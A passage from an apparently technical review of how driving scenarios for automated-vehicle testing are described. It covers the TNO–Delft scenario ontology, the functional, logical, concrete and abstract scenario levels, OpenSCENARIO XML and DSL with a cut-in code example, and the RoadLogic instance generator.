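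The mismatch probably comes from the recording. De Gelder points out that the pedestrian in the test sets off when the car is 20 metres away, as in the recorded scenario. There, too, the car would have passed ahead of the pedestrian if the driver had not braked. The driver was giving way in good time, as most drivers do, so a test with the same timing is not dangerous either. Anyone who derives tests from ordinary traffic has to check for this.

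To fix this, the trigger threshold should be *d*/*w* seconds, where *d* is the pedestrian's distance from the intended point of impact and *w* is the walking speed. For an impact at the middle of the car's front, *d* is 4.5 metres and *w* is 1 metre per second, so the threshold should be 4.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The pedestrian would then also start walking in the case of gentle braking. The tester could instead keep the 2.5 seconds and start the pedestrian at *y* = −4, which leaves the vehicle less room to react.

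De Gelder and colleagues suggest a further variation, in which the pedestrian notices the car and speeds up to 2 metres per second when it is one second away, to avoid a collision. With the original threshold and a car that holds its speed, the pedestrian is then at *y* = −4.5, and one second later at −2.5, 10 centimetres from the side of the car's path. If *x* marks the front or the centre of the car, the pedestrian walks into its side, so the extra activity would cause the collision it was meant to avoid.

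The example was meant to demonstrate the framework's structure, and none of these errors breaks the framework's rules, because every activity has a category and every parameter has a value. But whether the car and the pedestrian would meet depends on several values in different objects, and no object in the framework specifies that they should meet.

Established test procedures explicitly require this. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* is the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which most new light vehicles must meet from September 2029. The tester specifies where on the car's front the pedestrian dummy would be struck if nobody braked, and times the dummy to meet that point to within 15 centimetres. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, defines a pedestrian crossing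 scenario as one in which the front of the car strikes the pedestrian when no braking takes place. It then lists points of impact from 10% to 90% of the car's width.

Timing is easier to predict in both procedures than in a test of an automated vehicle. Under the US standard, the tester keeps the car within 1.6 km/h of the chosen speed until the system gives a warning or brakes. An automated vehicle chooses its own speed from the start, so the tester should simulate a car that never brakes to confirm that the chosen values produce a conflict.

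### One correction for a thousand recordings

Reusing categories is more useful in a large database than in this example, because a thousand recorded cases of braking can all refer to the single activity category "Braking". De Gelder and colleagues similarly argue that two scenario categories involving the same kind of pedestrian can share one actor category.

Sharing a category saves some typing, but its main benefit is easier maintenance. If every recording contained its own copy of the description, someone correcting a mistake would have to change a thousand copies and would probably miss a few. With a shared category, one correction applies to every recording. For example, the "Braking" category has the tag "Braking" in the paper but "Decelerating" in the thesis. With a shared category, changing the tag once would make every braking activity retrievable under the new word.

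The same edit would break any search that still used the old term. A query for "Braking" that once found a thousand activities would find none, although nobody had changed the recordings. An engineer who compared the two results might conclude that the data had disappeared.

A change to the equation can do more damage. The paper's name for *A*, the total change in speed, is "amplitude", a word that usually means half the distance between the extremes of a wave. If a maintainer changes the equation to match the usual meaning but leaves the stored values alone, the car at the zebra crossing still has *A* = −8, which now produces a change of −16. The car slows down, reverses, and after 4 seconds is back where it started, travelling backwards at 8 metres per second, when it should have stopped. The change in speed also doubles in every other recording that uses the model. Someone running a simulation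 would notice this error but might miss a smaller one.

Shared quantitative objects carry the same risk. The test uses the same pedestrian object as the recording, half a metre wide and dressed in blue. If somebody later corrects the colour in the recording, the test changes too, and it no longer describes the pedestrian that a vehicle faced when it passed last year. This is serious for a safety argument, because the reader of an old test report has to be able to reconstruct what the vehicle faced.

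De Gelder and colleagues list encapsulation among the benefits of their approach, quoting an earlier work's claim that "compatible changes can be made safely". It is difficult to know which changes are compatible. Every object in the framework has a unique identifier, but the published classes have no field for a version number.

People who maintain ontologies in other fields have the same problem. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, report that versioning often means putting a new date on the whole ontology without identifying which classes have changed. Someone who has imported only part of it cannot tell whether the update affects them. Fabry and colleagues propose managing each term separately. If a change affects a statement that specifies what a term means, the maintainer should create a new term. Any other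 change, such as an edit to a human-readable label, requires only a new version of the existing term. The proposal is still theoretical, and they leave the details of versioning to later work.

The rule is clear for some changes to "Braking". A different state variable or equation calls for a new category with a new identifier, while a spelling correction in the description needs only a new version. Changes to tags are harder to classify. Many databases use tags only as labels, but de Gelder and colleagues also use them to help decide which scenario categories an instance belongs to. Replacing "Braking" with "Decelerating" could change what a category contains, so it is safer to treat this as a change of meaning.

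The example shows why identifiers matter. The original scenario category and the one for the test have the same name, "Crossing pedestrian", and the same description, but the first has four acts and the second has one. A test report that gave only the name would not show which one the tester used. Readers could tell if the report recorded the identifier and version of every object, or if a frozen copy of all fourteen objects were stored with the result.

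Versioning loses part of the benefit of sharing a category, because when a maintainer creates a new "Braking" category, the thousand recordings still refer to the old one. Somebody has to decide whether to move them, depending on what changed. If only a tag is new, a program can update the references. A new equation requires new parameter values for each recording, and an engineer can fit those properly only if the database has kept the original speed measurements.

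## Functional, logical, concrete and abstract scenarios

The TNO–Delft framework has no level between a scenario category and a scenario instance. Much of the German literature adds one, in which each parameter has a range. Menzel and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as the second of three levels, one for each development phase they had identified in ISO 26262.

### One motorway curve at three levels

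In their example, a car follows a truck through a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. At the top level, this is a *functional scenario*, a description in words from an agreed vocabulary. An engineer creates a different functional scenario by changing a term, such as replacing "curve" with "straight".

In a *logical scenario*, parameters with ranges replace the terms. The lanes get a width, the curve a radius, and each vehicle a position along the lane. The engineer can add a probability distribution for how often each value occurs in real traffic, and conditions that link parameters. For example, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's.

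A *concrete scenario*, or scenario instance, takes one value from each range and satisfies the conditions. The table shows the example with invented figures.

| Level | Road | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Two-lane motorway, curve | A car follows a truck in the right-hand lane |
| Logical | Lane width 3.5–3.75 m, radius 600–900 m | Car at 0–150 m, truck at 50–200 m, truck ahead of car |
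| Concrete | Lane width 3.6 m, radius 750 m | Car at 40 m, truck at 90 m |

The condition is necessary because a program that drew the two positions independently and uniformly from these ranges would put the car ahead of the truck 22% of the time. But the condition is weaker than the word it replaces. A car at 0 metres and a truck at 200 metres satisfy it, although at 80 km/h the car would be nine seconds behind, and few people would call that following. Menzel and colleagues deliberately kept their list of parameters short, and note that the truck alone could also have dimensions, a weight and an engine power.

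### From keywords to parameters

Someone has to translate the words of a functional scenario into parameters, and two people may do it differently. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that automates this translation for German motorways. Its input is a set of functional scenarios that another program has composed from a fixed vocabulary. Each scenario has a start scene, an end scene and a manoeuvre for every vehicle.

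The tool first assigns each term the parameters that the simulator's file formats require, then works out how the parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies concern arrangement, such as which lane each vehicle is in and which is ahead. Others link the parameters of different objects. A vehicle that approaches another from behind must be the faster of the two, and lanes must have the same width where two road sections join. A third group links the parameters of a single object. For example, the length of a crest in the road is usually calculated as approximately *R* · |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *R* is its radius and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the slopes on either side. A crest with a radius of 10,000 metres between a 2% climb and a 2% descent is therefore about 400 metres long.

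The tool then writes the road and the traffic to files that a simulator can run. Each parameter has one valid default value, and a separate file contains the rules a later program needs to generate other valid combinations. The output is therefore not yet a full logical scenario.

Menzel and colleagues generated more than 10,000 functional scenarios and picked 30 that covered nine aspects of the program. All 30 ran in the simulator as described, but they concede that this is not formally an evaluation. Even if the 30 had been a random sample, nearly 10% of the scenarios, or almost 1,000 of the 10,000, could still fail.

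The simulator also controlled every vehicle in these runs. An automated vehicle under test makes its own decisions, so the manoeuvres could differ from those in the functional scenario. Menzel and colleagues left that problem for future work.

### Constraints instead of commands

A logical scenario is vulnerable to this problem because it consists of commands with adjustable settings. For the cut-in, a command might be to move into the left-hand lane over 3 to 6 seconds when the gap is between 10 and 80 metres. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the other car still carries out the command, but the result may barely count as a cut-in.

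The alternative is to specify the conditions a scenario must meet and let software work out how to meet them. For example, the other car must start in the right-hand lane and later be in the left-hand lane, less than one second ahead of the ego vehicle. A formal set of such constraints is an *abstract scenario*, and every instance that satisfies them belongs to it. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* and placed it between the functional and logical levels. Their wider aim was to reduce the endless variety of traffic to a manageable set of descriptions that explain how critical situations arise.

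Constraints also let testers write down the purpose of a test. For the zebra-crossing test, an abstract scenario could require the pedestrian to set off when the car and the pedestrian would reach the same point at the same time if neither changed speed. Software could then reject the faulty 2.5-second trigger before anyone ran the test.

A logical scenario could in principle include this condition too, because the 2018 definition allows conditions between parameters. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) report that practitioners did not adopt that part of the definition, so it never entered the standard file format. They attribute the demand for logic-based descriptions to increasingly complex operational design domains, especially in cities.

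Steimle and colleagues left the fourth level, the abstract scenario, out of their 2021 taxonomy because work on it was still in progress. FAME's *Abstract scenario* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, now cites the international standard ISO 34501:2022 for it. The entry describes an abstract scenario as a formal description derived from a functional scenario, with terms closely tied to an ontology.

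### A collision at four levels

Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, describe one collision at all four levels.

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle drives below 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a two-lane highway and hits an obstacle ahead |
| Abstract | The ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h or more, with a lane to its left and an obstacle at most 20 m ahead, and then touches the obstacle |
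| Logical | Speed 100–150 km/h; lanes 3–3.75 m wide; ego vehicle and obstacle each at 80–100 m, with the obstacle ahead |
| Concrete | Speed 125 km/h; lanes 3.75 m wide; ego vehicle at 80 m, obstacle at 92 m |

The abstract scenario does not specify the weather, the shape of the road or any other traffic. The logical scenario must list every parameter that will vary, including the lane widths, which are absent from the abstract scenario.

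The four levels are not quite consistent. The ego vehicle drives below 100 km/h in the functional scenario but at 100 km/h or more in the other three, so the concrete scenario is not an example of the functional one. The article's text also gives the distance to the obstacle as at least 20 metres, while the formal chart gives it as at most 20, and only the chart fits the figures at the lower levels. Both mistakes are in the prose. Software can check an instance against a range or a formula, but not against a functional scenario, because it has no formal meaning.

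### Functions and formulas

To compare the levels precisely, Neurohr and colleagues gave three of them mathematical definitions in 2025 and left out functional scenarios, which are ordinary language. A concrete scenario is a function that assigns a scene to each moment,

*C*: *T* → *S*,

where *T* is a span of time and *S* is the set of possible scenes. The function must be piecewise continuous, which means that it may jump at isolated moments but otherwise changes without gaps. In their example, a scene consists of one vehicle's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the vehicle moves steadily for 20 seconds:

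*C*(*t*) = (−50 + 10*t*, 100 − 5*t*, 10, −5).

The 2018 definition did not make clear whether a concrete scenario specifies the whole course of events or only the starting conditions. Neurohr and colleagues separate the two. A *trajectory-level* concrete scenario is the complete function. An *attribute-level* one fixes the starting scene but leaves open which models will drive the vehicles, so the course of events emerges only when someone runs it. In the zebra crossing example, the recording is at trajectory level because it has activities for the car and the pedestrian throughout, while the test is at attribute level because the automated vehicle controls its own driving.

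A logical scenario is a function that assigns a concrete scenario to each choice of parameter values,

*L*: *X* → 𝒞,

where *X* is the parameter space and 𝒞 is the set of concrete scenarios. If the vehicle's speed in the first direction becomes a parameter *v* between 8 and 12, then *L*(*v*) is the scenario in which the vehicle is at (−50 + *vt*, 100 − 5*t*) at time *t*. With *v* = 10, this is the original example.

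An abstract scenario is a formula in a temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Neurohr and colleagues give the example

(−50, 100, 10, −5) ∧ ◊((150, 0, 10, −5) ∨ (0, 0, 0, 0)),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ◊ means "eventually". The vehicle starts as before and eventually either passes the point (150, 0) at its original velocity or comes to rest at (0, 0). The steady drive qualifies because it reaches (150, 0) after 20 seconds.

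A drive in which the vehicle disappears and reappears at (0, 0) does too, since a piecewise continuous function may jump. To rule this out, an abstract scenario normally includes a *world model*, a set of further formulas that describe how vehicles can move. The example leaves it out for simplicity.

### Can constraints describe more than commands?

Using these definitions, Neurohr and colleagues ask whether any set of instances can be described by a logical scenario but not an abstract one, or vice versa. They sketch a proof that every logical scenario has an equivalent abstract one. For the example with a variable speed, the formula requires that there is some *v* between 8 and 12 for which the vehicle is always where *L*(*v*) puts it. The proof constructs a special logic around the models in question, so it does not guarantee that any existing language can express the formula.

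Their first theorem is that some abstract scenario has no logical equivalent. The proof sketch compares the sizes of infinite sets. If an indicator lamp can be on or off at every instant, regardless of its state a moment before, each possible course is a function from the real numbers to {0, 1}. There are 2^|ℝ| such functions, which is a larger infinity than |ℝ|, the number of real numbers. A logical scenario has finitely many real parameters, so it can produce at most |ℝ| instances, too few to cover all the functions.

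This argument conflicts with the paper's own definitions. Neurohr and colleagues require concrete scenarios, and everything a formula allows, to be piecewise continuous, but most of the functions counted in the argument are not. One example is a lamp that is on at every rational moment and off at every irrational one. A lamp whose state is piecewise continuous switches only finitely often in any finite period, so its initial state and a list of switching times describe it completely, and there are only |ℝ| such lists.

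The same is true of positions and speeds. If two continuous functions agree at every rational time, they agree everywhere, so a countable list of real numbers is enough to describe each continuous stretch. The number of such lists is

|ℝ|^|ℕ| = |ℝ|.

As long as a scene consists of finitely many real numbers, there are no more admissible instances than points in a single parameter range, so the gap in the proof sketch disappears. Neurohr and colleagues make the same calculation for discrete time, where they accept that a set of this size always fits into the parameter space of a logical scenario.

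The theorem may still hold for other reasons. For example, the paper does not specify what a scene contains, so the set of scenes could be defined to be larger than ℝ, although no finite list of measurements would produce such a set.

A more realistic reason is that a model, by definition, gives each scene only one continuation. Suppose a scene consists of a car's position and speed, and the car waits at a junction for 3 seconds before pulling away. The scenes at 1 second and 2 seconds are identical, so the model must continue from both in the same way, and the car can never leave. A formula can depend on earlier scenes, so an abstract scenario can include the car that pulls away, while no logical scenario can.

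Adding a clock to the scene removes this obstacle, because no scene then repeats. If *c*(*t*) is a recorded state at time *t*, a model can take any state *s* at clock time τ to

*s* + *c*(τ + θ) − *c*(τ)

after another θ seconds. This satisfies the definition and replays the recording exactly. The paper sets no limits on how a parameter selects a model, so a single real number could pick out any recording in the set. Such a parameter would be useless to a tester, since neighbouring values could stand for unrelated traffic. But it does mean that the answer depends on what goes into a scene, and the functions from ℝ to {0, 1} have no bearing on it.

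Neurohr and colleagues expect the two kinds of description to be equally expressive in practice. The error in the proof sketch gives no reason to doubt that.

### The effort of writing a scenario

In practice, abstract and logical scenarios differ in how much someone has to write. Suppose a car may be in the left or the right lane at each of ten successive seconds. An abstract scenario can cover all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences with a single constraint, and the constraint stays the same length for twenty seconds, which allow about a million sequences. A logical scenario needs a separate parameter for each second.

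Neurohr and colleagues sketch a proof of a theorem along these lines, in which the logical scenario's size grows like 2ⁿ for *n* steps because they count the values in the parameter space. By that measure, any logical scenario with even one continuous range is infinitely large. An engineer would write *n* parameters with two options each, so there is a real saving, but it is far from exponential.

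The tractor example is more persuasive. On a rural road, three cars are stuck behind a tractor, two cars are coming the other way, and by the end all three have overtaken the tractor. The abstract scenario describes the beginning and the end but not what happens in between. The three cars can overtake in 6 orders and finish in 6 orders, and the oncoming cars can pass before, between or after them in 10 ways, which makes 360 combinations. With five cars behind the tractor and four oncoming, there are 1.8 million. A logical scenario could list the options, but someone would have to build driver models that can carry out each one.

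The drawback of brevity is that a constraint allows everything it does not exclude. The tractor's speed has an upper limit of 40 km/h but no lower limit, so, as Neurohr and colleagues point out, the tractor could stop in the road or even reverse.

### Generating and recognising instances

Constraints make an abstract scenario easier to write but make it harder to generate instances to run. A program can generate thousands of instances of a logical scenario in seconds by drawing a value for each parameter. For an abstract scenario, it has to solve the constraints. This problem is undecidable for some logics, which means that no algorithm can always tell whether a solution exists.

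A program can also guess solutions and discard those that break the constraints, but this may take a very long time. If a scenario requires ten cars in a particular order and the program draws their positions independently, only one draw in 3.6 million succeeds. The comparison is a little unfair to abstract scenarios, because their solutions are complete trajectories, while a draw from a logical scenario still has to be run in a simulator. Complete trajectories are also limited for testing, because they include a path for the automated vehicle that the real software need not follow.

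Recorded traffic is easier to match to an abstract scenario, which is defined by constraints, than to a logical scenario, which is defined by a model with parameter ranges. In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, a vehicle's position is 2*t* for ten seconds, and the logical scenario has the model *xt* with *x* between 1 and 3. The recording belongs to the scenario because *x* = 2 reproduces it. But if the position deviates by up to a centimetre, as in 2*t* + 0.01 sin *t*, no value of *x* fits exactly. An abstract scenario that requires a speed between 1 and 3 metres per second includes both recordings, and a program can check this without searching for a parameter value.

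Neurohr and colleagues rate logical scenarios as unsuitable for this task. That rating is too strict if a tester accepts approximate matches. Steimle and colleagues expect engineers to assign each concrete scenario from a test drive to one or more logical scenarios, but real measurements can be matched this way only within some tolerance. The tolerance then becomes part of the scenario's definition, so two teams that choose different tolerances will count different numbers of cut-ins.

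### Where categories and instances fit

De Gelder and colleagues mention all four levels when they introduce the scenario category. The levels correspond to parts of their framework as follows.

| Level | Closest counterpart in the TNO–Delft framework |
|---|---|
| Functional | The description in words of a scenario category |
| Abstract | A scenario category with formal rules for membership added |
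| Logical | A scenario category with parameter ranges and conditions added |
| Concrete, attribute level | A scenario instance in which the ego vehicle has a goal |
| Concrete, trajectory level | A scenario instance with activities for every actor |

A scenario category is more formal than a functional scenario because it includes acts and equations, but it lacks the constraints that determine which instances belong to an abstract scenario. A temporal-logic formula can also specify the order of events in a cut-in, which a scenario category cannot do.

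The framework has no class for logical scenarios, which fit neither of its two definitions. A logical scenario covers many instances, as a category does, but its ranges are quantitative. The equations in a category already supply the parameters, so for the "Braking" category an engineer would only need to add ranges, such as a starting speed of 8 to 35 metres per second and a change in speed *A* of −35 to −5 metres per second. A condition that the magnitude of *A* must not exceed the starting speed would prevent a negative final speed.

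TNO's researchers have in effect always worked with logical scenarios. In an earlier method, de Gelder and Paardekooper fitted probability distributions to the parameters of recorded scenarios and drew new test cases from those distributions. Menzel and colleagues point out that the fitted description is equivalent to a logical scenario.

### Two levels or more

*Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems*, by Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings at the University of Warwick, also uses two levels. One is for regulators and system engineers, who need readable text, and the other is for simulators and test tracks. The second level holds both ranges and single values because they use the same notation. A lane width, for example, can be 3.5 to 4.5 metres or exactly 4 metres, and if it is a range, the team's software picks a value from it. The best argument against a separate logical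 level is that a single value is just a very narrow range.

However, the two schemes divide scenarios by different criteria. The Warwick scheme separates what people read from what machines run, so it treats a parameter range as machine-readable detail. The TNO–Delft framework separates descriptions of many cases from descriptions of a single case, which would put a range with the categories. Two organisations could therefore both report using two levels, yet classify the same cut-in, described with parameter ranges, at different levels.

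The argument for a separate logical level is that testing tools use it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic literature review, found that most methods search for dangerous concrete scenarios within a given logical one. Other methods use the parameter distributions to estimate how often a system would fail across the whole logical scenario. Both need parameter ranges, so if a database stores only categories and instances, each user has to supply the ranges.

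Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *On the Need for Multi-Level ADS Scenarios*, want more levels for a different reason. Scenario databases tend to store roads as detailed data, such as the exact coordinates of every lane boundary, so an engineer who wants all the crossings where four roads meet has to work them out from the coordinates. They propose five levels for the map alone, starting with the network of roads and crossings, then adding the shape of the roads, the layout of the lanes, the permitted routes, and finally details such as potholes. A search for scenarios in which a vehicle leaves the road could start with sharp curves, add other traffic to the most promising ones, and then add fog. They had not yet built the system they proposed.

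Klikovits and Arcaini order descriptions by how much detail they contain, while Menzel and colleagues order them by how far they fix parameter values. These properties can vary independently. For example, a description that includes every pothole can still give each one a range of depths, and a description of only the road network can fix the number of crossings. Anyone using both orderings would need a two-dimensional grid to classify each description.

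ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the current OpenSCENARIO standard, treats the levels as reference points on a continuous spectrum. One scenario is more abstract than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. "An emergency vehicle cuts in" is more abstract than "a police car cuts in", although both are abstract scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues use the same relation, which they call "includes", so nested categories can express any number of degrees of generality within the two-way split.

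The two-way split has no place for ranges and conditions. Adding one class, linked to the category whose parameters it restricts, would be enough to fix this without changing existing recordings. Full abstract scenarios would require much more, because the database would need a constraint language and software to solve the constraints.

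## OpenSCENARIO: a standard language for declaring scenarios and generating instances

ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, publishes two standards for driving scenarios under the name OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format in which an engineer specifies who does what and when. OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is a programming language in which the engineer states the conditions a scenario must meet, and software looks for runs that meet them. The two standards began as versions 1.x and 2.x of a single standard. ASAM's *Backward compatibility* explains that ASAM separated them to prevent confusion and does not directly support conversion from one to the other.

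### Triggers, actions and a second file for ranges

An XML scenario is a storyboard made up of stories, which consist of acts (not the same as acts in the TNO–Delft framework). An act begins when a condition is met. Within it, events determine when something happens and actions determine what happens. For the cut-in, the condition could be that the gap has shrunk to 20 metres, and the action could be that the other car moves one lane to the left. ASAM (2026) intends the format mainly for predictable, highly precise scenarios, but warns that results may differ between simulators.

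ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* calls OpenSCENARIO 1.0 "a low-level and concrete specification format". Version 1.1 added parameter ranges, which go in a separate file that refers to the scenario. According to ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file*, an engineer can list values or give a range with a step width, and the software then runs every combination. For example, gaps of 10 to 80 metres in steps of 10, with speed differences of 0 to 15 metres per second in steps of 5, make 8 × 4 = 32 runs. The engineer can also have the software draw values at random from a normal, uniform or other distribution.

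Each random distribution applies to a single parameter, so the distributions cannot guarantee that the truck stays ahead of the car in Menzel and colleagues' motorway curve scenario. To link parameters, an engineer has to list complete sets of values.

### Does the 2022 criticism still hold?

In 2022, de Gelder and colleagues criticised OpenSCENARIO for lacking a qualitative level. They cited the standard as of August 2020, when only version 1.0 was out. Their criticism was correct for that version and still applies to OpenSCENARIO XML.

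| Version | Released | How it leaves values open | Qualitative level |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML 1.0 | 2020 | No ranges | No |
| XML 1.1 | March 2021 | Ranges and distributions in a second file | No |
| DSL 2.0 | Mid-2022 | Constraints | Yes |
| DSL 2.2.0 | March 2026 | Constraints | Yes |
| XML 1.4.0 | May 2026 | Ranges and distributions in a second file | No |

Version 1.1 turned concrete scenarios into logical ones but added no qualitative category above them, because a range of 10 to 80 metres is still quantitative. The DSL adds such a category by letting an engineer declare a cut-in as an abstract scenario, without giving any speed or distance. Software can then check whether a given run belongs to that category, which de Gelder and colleagues had left to tags and future work.

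The DSL also has a glossary, which partly addresses their complaint about undefined terms, but its definitions are looser than theirs. In ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, an event is "a named trigger indicating the occurrence of a particular situation", and how an action is carried out is outside the standard's scope. The glossary defines "scenario instance" as the run itself, not a description of it.

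The TNO–Delft categories still have one advantage over the DSL, which is that their activity categories include equations. The DSL's basic driving action has no equation, so it can cover a driver who brakes, eases off and brakes again, but engineers have no common parameters to measure across recordings. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), the DSL also has no built-in probability distributions, so users must supply them through external software. In this respect, the older XML standard is better equipped for estimating how often a system would fail.

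### A vocabulary that users can extend

The DSL comes with a *domain model*, a library of the things and behaviours used in scenarios. ASAM's *Domain model introduction* (2026) lists three kinds of top-level entity: physical objects, the environment and maps. Physical objects include vehicles, people and animals. The environment has actions that change the weather, and maps describe roads abstractly, for example as any road with at least two lanes. The library also defines units, so that software can distinguish a length from a speed.

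Actors perform actions. ASAM gives a rock on the road as an example of an actor. In the TNO–Delft framework, the rock would be an actor only if it changed during the scenario, for instance by rolling. The main action for a vehicle is `drive`, which *modifiers* such as `speed`, `lane` and `position` constrain. A modifier can apply throughout the action or only at its start or end.

Users can add whatever the domain model lacks. ASAM's *Extending the domain model* shows how to give the existing actor `person` a new action, `jump`. For a horse that gallops across the road, the user defines a new actor and gives it a `gallop` action.

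Users have to define even the cut-in themselves. ASAM gives a cut-in by an emergency vehicle as an example of an abstract scenario, but according to comments in the code, both the cut-in and the emergency vehicle would have to be defined first. In ASAM's *Writing reusable scenarios*, the other vehicle starts behind the ego vehicle, overtakes it and then changes lane, whereas in the motorway example used so far, it starts ahead and is slower. Two companies could therefore each define `cut_in` in valid code, exchange files and count different things under the same name. ASAM is trying to harmonise terms across its own standards, partly through its OpenXOntology project, but the definitions that companies add are not part of any standard.

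### A cut-in in the language

The motorway cut-in could look like this in the DSL. Everything after a `#` is a comment.

```
import osc.standard

scenario cut_in:
    ego: vehicle
    other: vehicle               # open: car or lorry, model, colour
    stretch: road with:
        keep(it.min_lanes >= 2)  # fixed: two lanes or more; open: where
    gap: length with:
        keep(it in [10m..80m])   # open within this range

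    do parallel(duration: [3s..6s]):   # open within this range
        ego.drive() with:
            along(stretch)
            # fixed: ego is faster; open: both speeds
            speed([1kph..54kph], faster_than: other, at: start)
        other.drive() with:
            along(stretch)
            # fixed: starts to the right of ego and ahead of it
            lane(side_of: ego, side: right, at: start)
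            position(distance: gap, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
            # fixed: ends in the same lane as ego, still ahead
            lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
            position([1m..80m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

The upper half declares the vehicles, the road and the gap, and `keep` introduces a constraint. The lower half, after `do`, describes what happens, and `parallel` means both vehicles drive at the same time. The code does not specify the weather, the shape of the road or any other traffic, so these are unconstrained.

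A tester who wants the version with a 20-metre gap can leave this file alone and load a second one with it:

```
extend cut_in:
    keep(gap == 20m)
```

ASAM recommends working this way and advises against writing starting speeds and positions into the reusable part. For instance, a tester cannot run two cut-ins in a row if a cut-in always starts from the same positions.

Extensions solve part of the problem of maintaining shared categories, because users can adapt the shared file without editing it. However, the meaning of `cut_in` in a test then depends on which extensions the tester loaded, so the test report must also list them.

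The description is still not an instance, and software cannot pick each remaining value separately, because the values may conflict. In ASAM's concrete example, a car accelerates from a standstill to 60 km/h in 24 seconds while it moves from 50 metres along the road to 250. These values are consistent, because a car that accelerates steadily covers exactly 200 metres in that time. The logical version has ranges instead, which allow the car to cover 325 metres in the same 24 seconds while its speed goes from 0 to 40 km/h. Steady acceleration would take it only 133 metres, so to cover 325 it would have to go well above 40 km/h and then brake.

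### From a declaration to a run

The standard defines which runs satisfy a declaration but not how to find them. A tool may produce one valid run, a representative selection, or runs that help meet a coverage goal. Two tools that follow the standard can therefore generate very different tests from the same declaration of a cut-in. Another laboratory repeating a test needs the generated instance as well as the declaration. ASAM (2026) mentions generating concrete XML scenarios from abstract DSL ones as a reason to keep the two standards aligned.

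The simplest way to run a DSL file is to treat it as a script. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) presents a compiler that turns the file into a behaviour tree, a branching structure of tasks that the open-source simulator CARLA runs step by step. In the demonstration, a lorry overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and brakes, and the ego vehicle swerves. The compiler needs no solver, but there is little to solve here because the script supplies nearly all the speeds and distances. The script also dictates the swerve, which in a real test would be up to the automated vehicle. Gamage and Gamage estimate that a scenario takes 150 to 300 lines in XML and 20 to 50 in the DSL, although their own demonstration takes 129.

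RoadLogic, an open-source program, searches for the missing values. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into planning, driving and checking.

RoadLogic first translates the declaration into an automaton, a chart of the scenario's stages and the conditions for moving from one to the next. It then plans using *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which the programmer writes rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that obey all of them. RoadLogic divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, every vehicle can change its speed and move at most one lane sideways. General rules forbid collisions, stopping and two lane changes in immediate succession. The solver tries longer and longer plans until one meets all the conditions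 in the right order. A plan for the cut-in could look like this:

| Time | Ego vehicle (35 m/s) | Other car (25 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, left lane | 60 m, right lane |
| 2 s | 70 m, left lane | 110 m, right lane |
| 4 s | 140 m, left lane | 160 m, left lane |

In the plan, a car can jump from one lane to the next between two steps, which no real car can do. A *motion planner*, software that computes paths a vehicle can physically follow, therefore takes the plan as a list of waypoints and drives each vehicle through them in simulation. RoadLogic uses an existing planner called FrenetiX, which generates many short candidate paths, discards those that are unsafe or impossible, and picks the one that scores best on risk, comfort and distance from the route.

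The motion planner may reach a waypoint late or miss it, so a *monitor* checks the finished run against the automaton. If the run breaks a condition, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

The two programs also interpret `one_of` differently. RoadLogic accepts a run that satisfies any one of the alternatives. This fits an example from ASAM in which one of several mishaps occurs, such as a snowstorm or a mechanical failure. Gamage and Gamage's compiler starts all the alternatives together and stops when one finishes. Their script relies on this to let the ego vehicle drive until the gap closes. The same file could therefore produce different traffic in each program, even though both are meant to implement the standard.

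### What RoadLogic achieved

Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven declarations: following a car, overtaking, three variations on overtaking, changing lane and avoiding a parked vehicle. In the first experiment, the solver chose all the open values. It produced ten runs per declaration, and all 70 satisfied their declarations. Most declarations took minutes, and the simulation usually took longer than the planning.

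The ten runs for each declaration were very similar because the solver tends to create a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one. The seventy successes are therefore weaker evidence than seventy independent ones would be, and ten nearly identical cut-ins would be of little use to a tester.

In the second experiment, RoadLogic drew values such as the starting distances at random and had the solver plan with those values fixed, with 50 runs per declaration. The runs varied much more, but they took longer to compute, and some violated their declarations or timed out. This trade-off is expected because a solver that can choose every value can avoid the difficult combinations that testers often want.

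Bartocci and colleagues measured variety crudely, by dividing the number of road cells that vehicles used in both runs by the number they used in at least one. The measure ignores when a vehicle was in a cell, so a gentle cut-in and a dangerous one could count as the same if the vehicles used the same cells. Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss differences in speed and interaction.

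RoadLogic also handles only part of the language. It does not yet support events or roads other than motorways, and the experiments involved few vehicles. Every vehicle starts from a standstill, so a cut-in at 126 km/h would require a long acceleration first. The rules against collisions and small gaps make the plans plausible, but they may exclude the close encounters that testers most want. Bartocci and colleagues ask which of these assumptions should be stated in the declaration and which should apply to every scenario without being stated.

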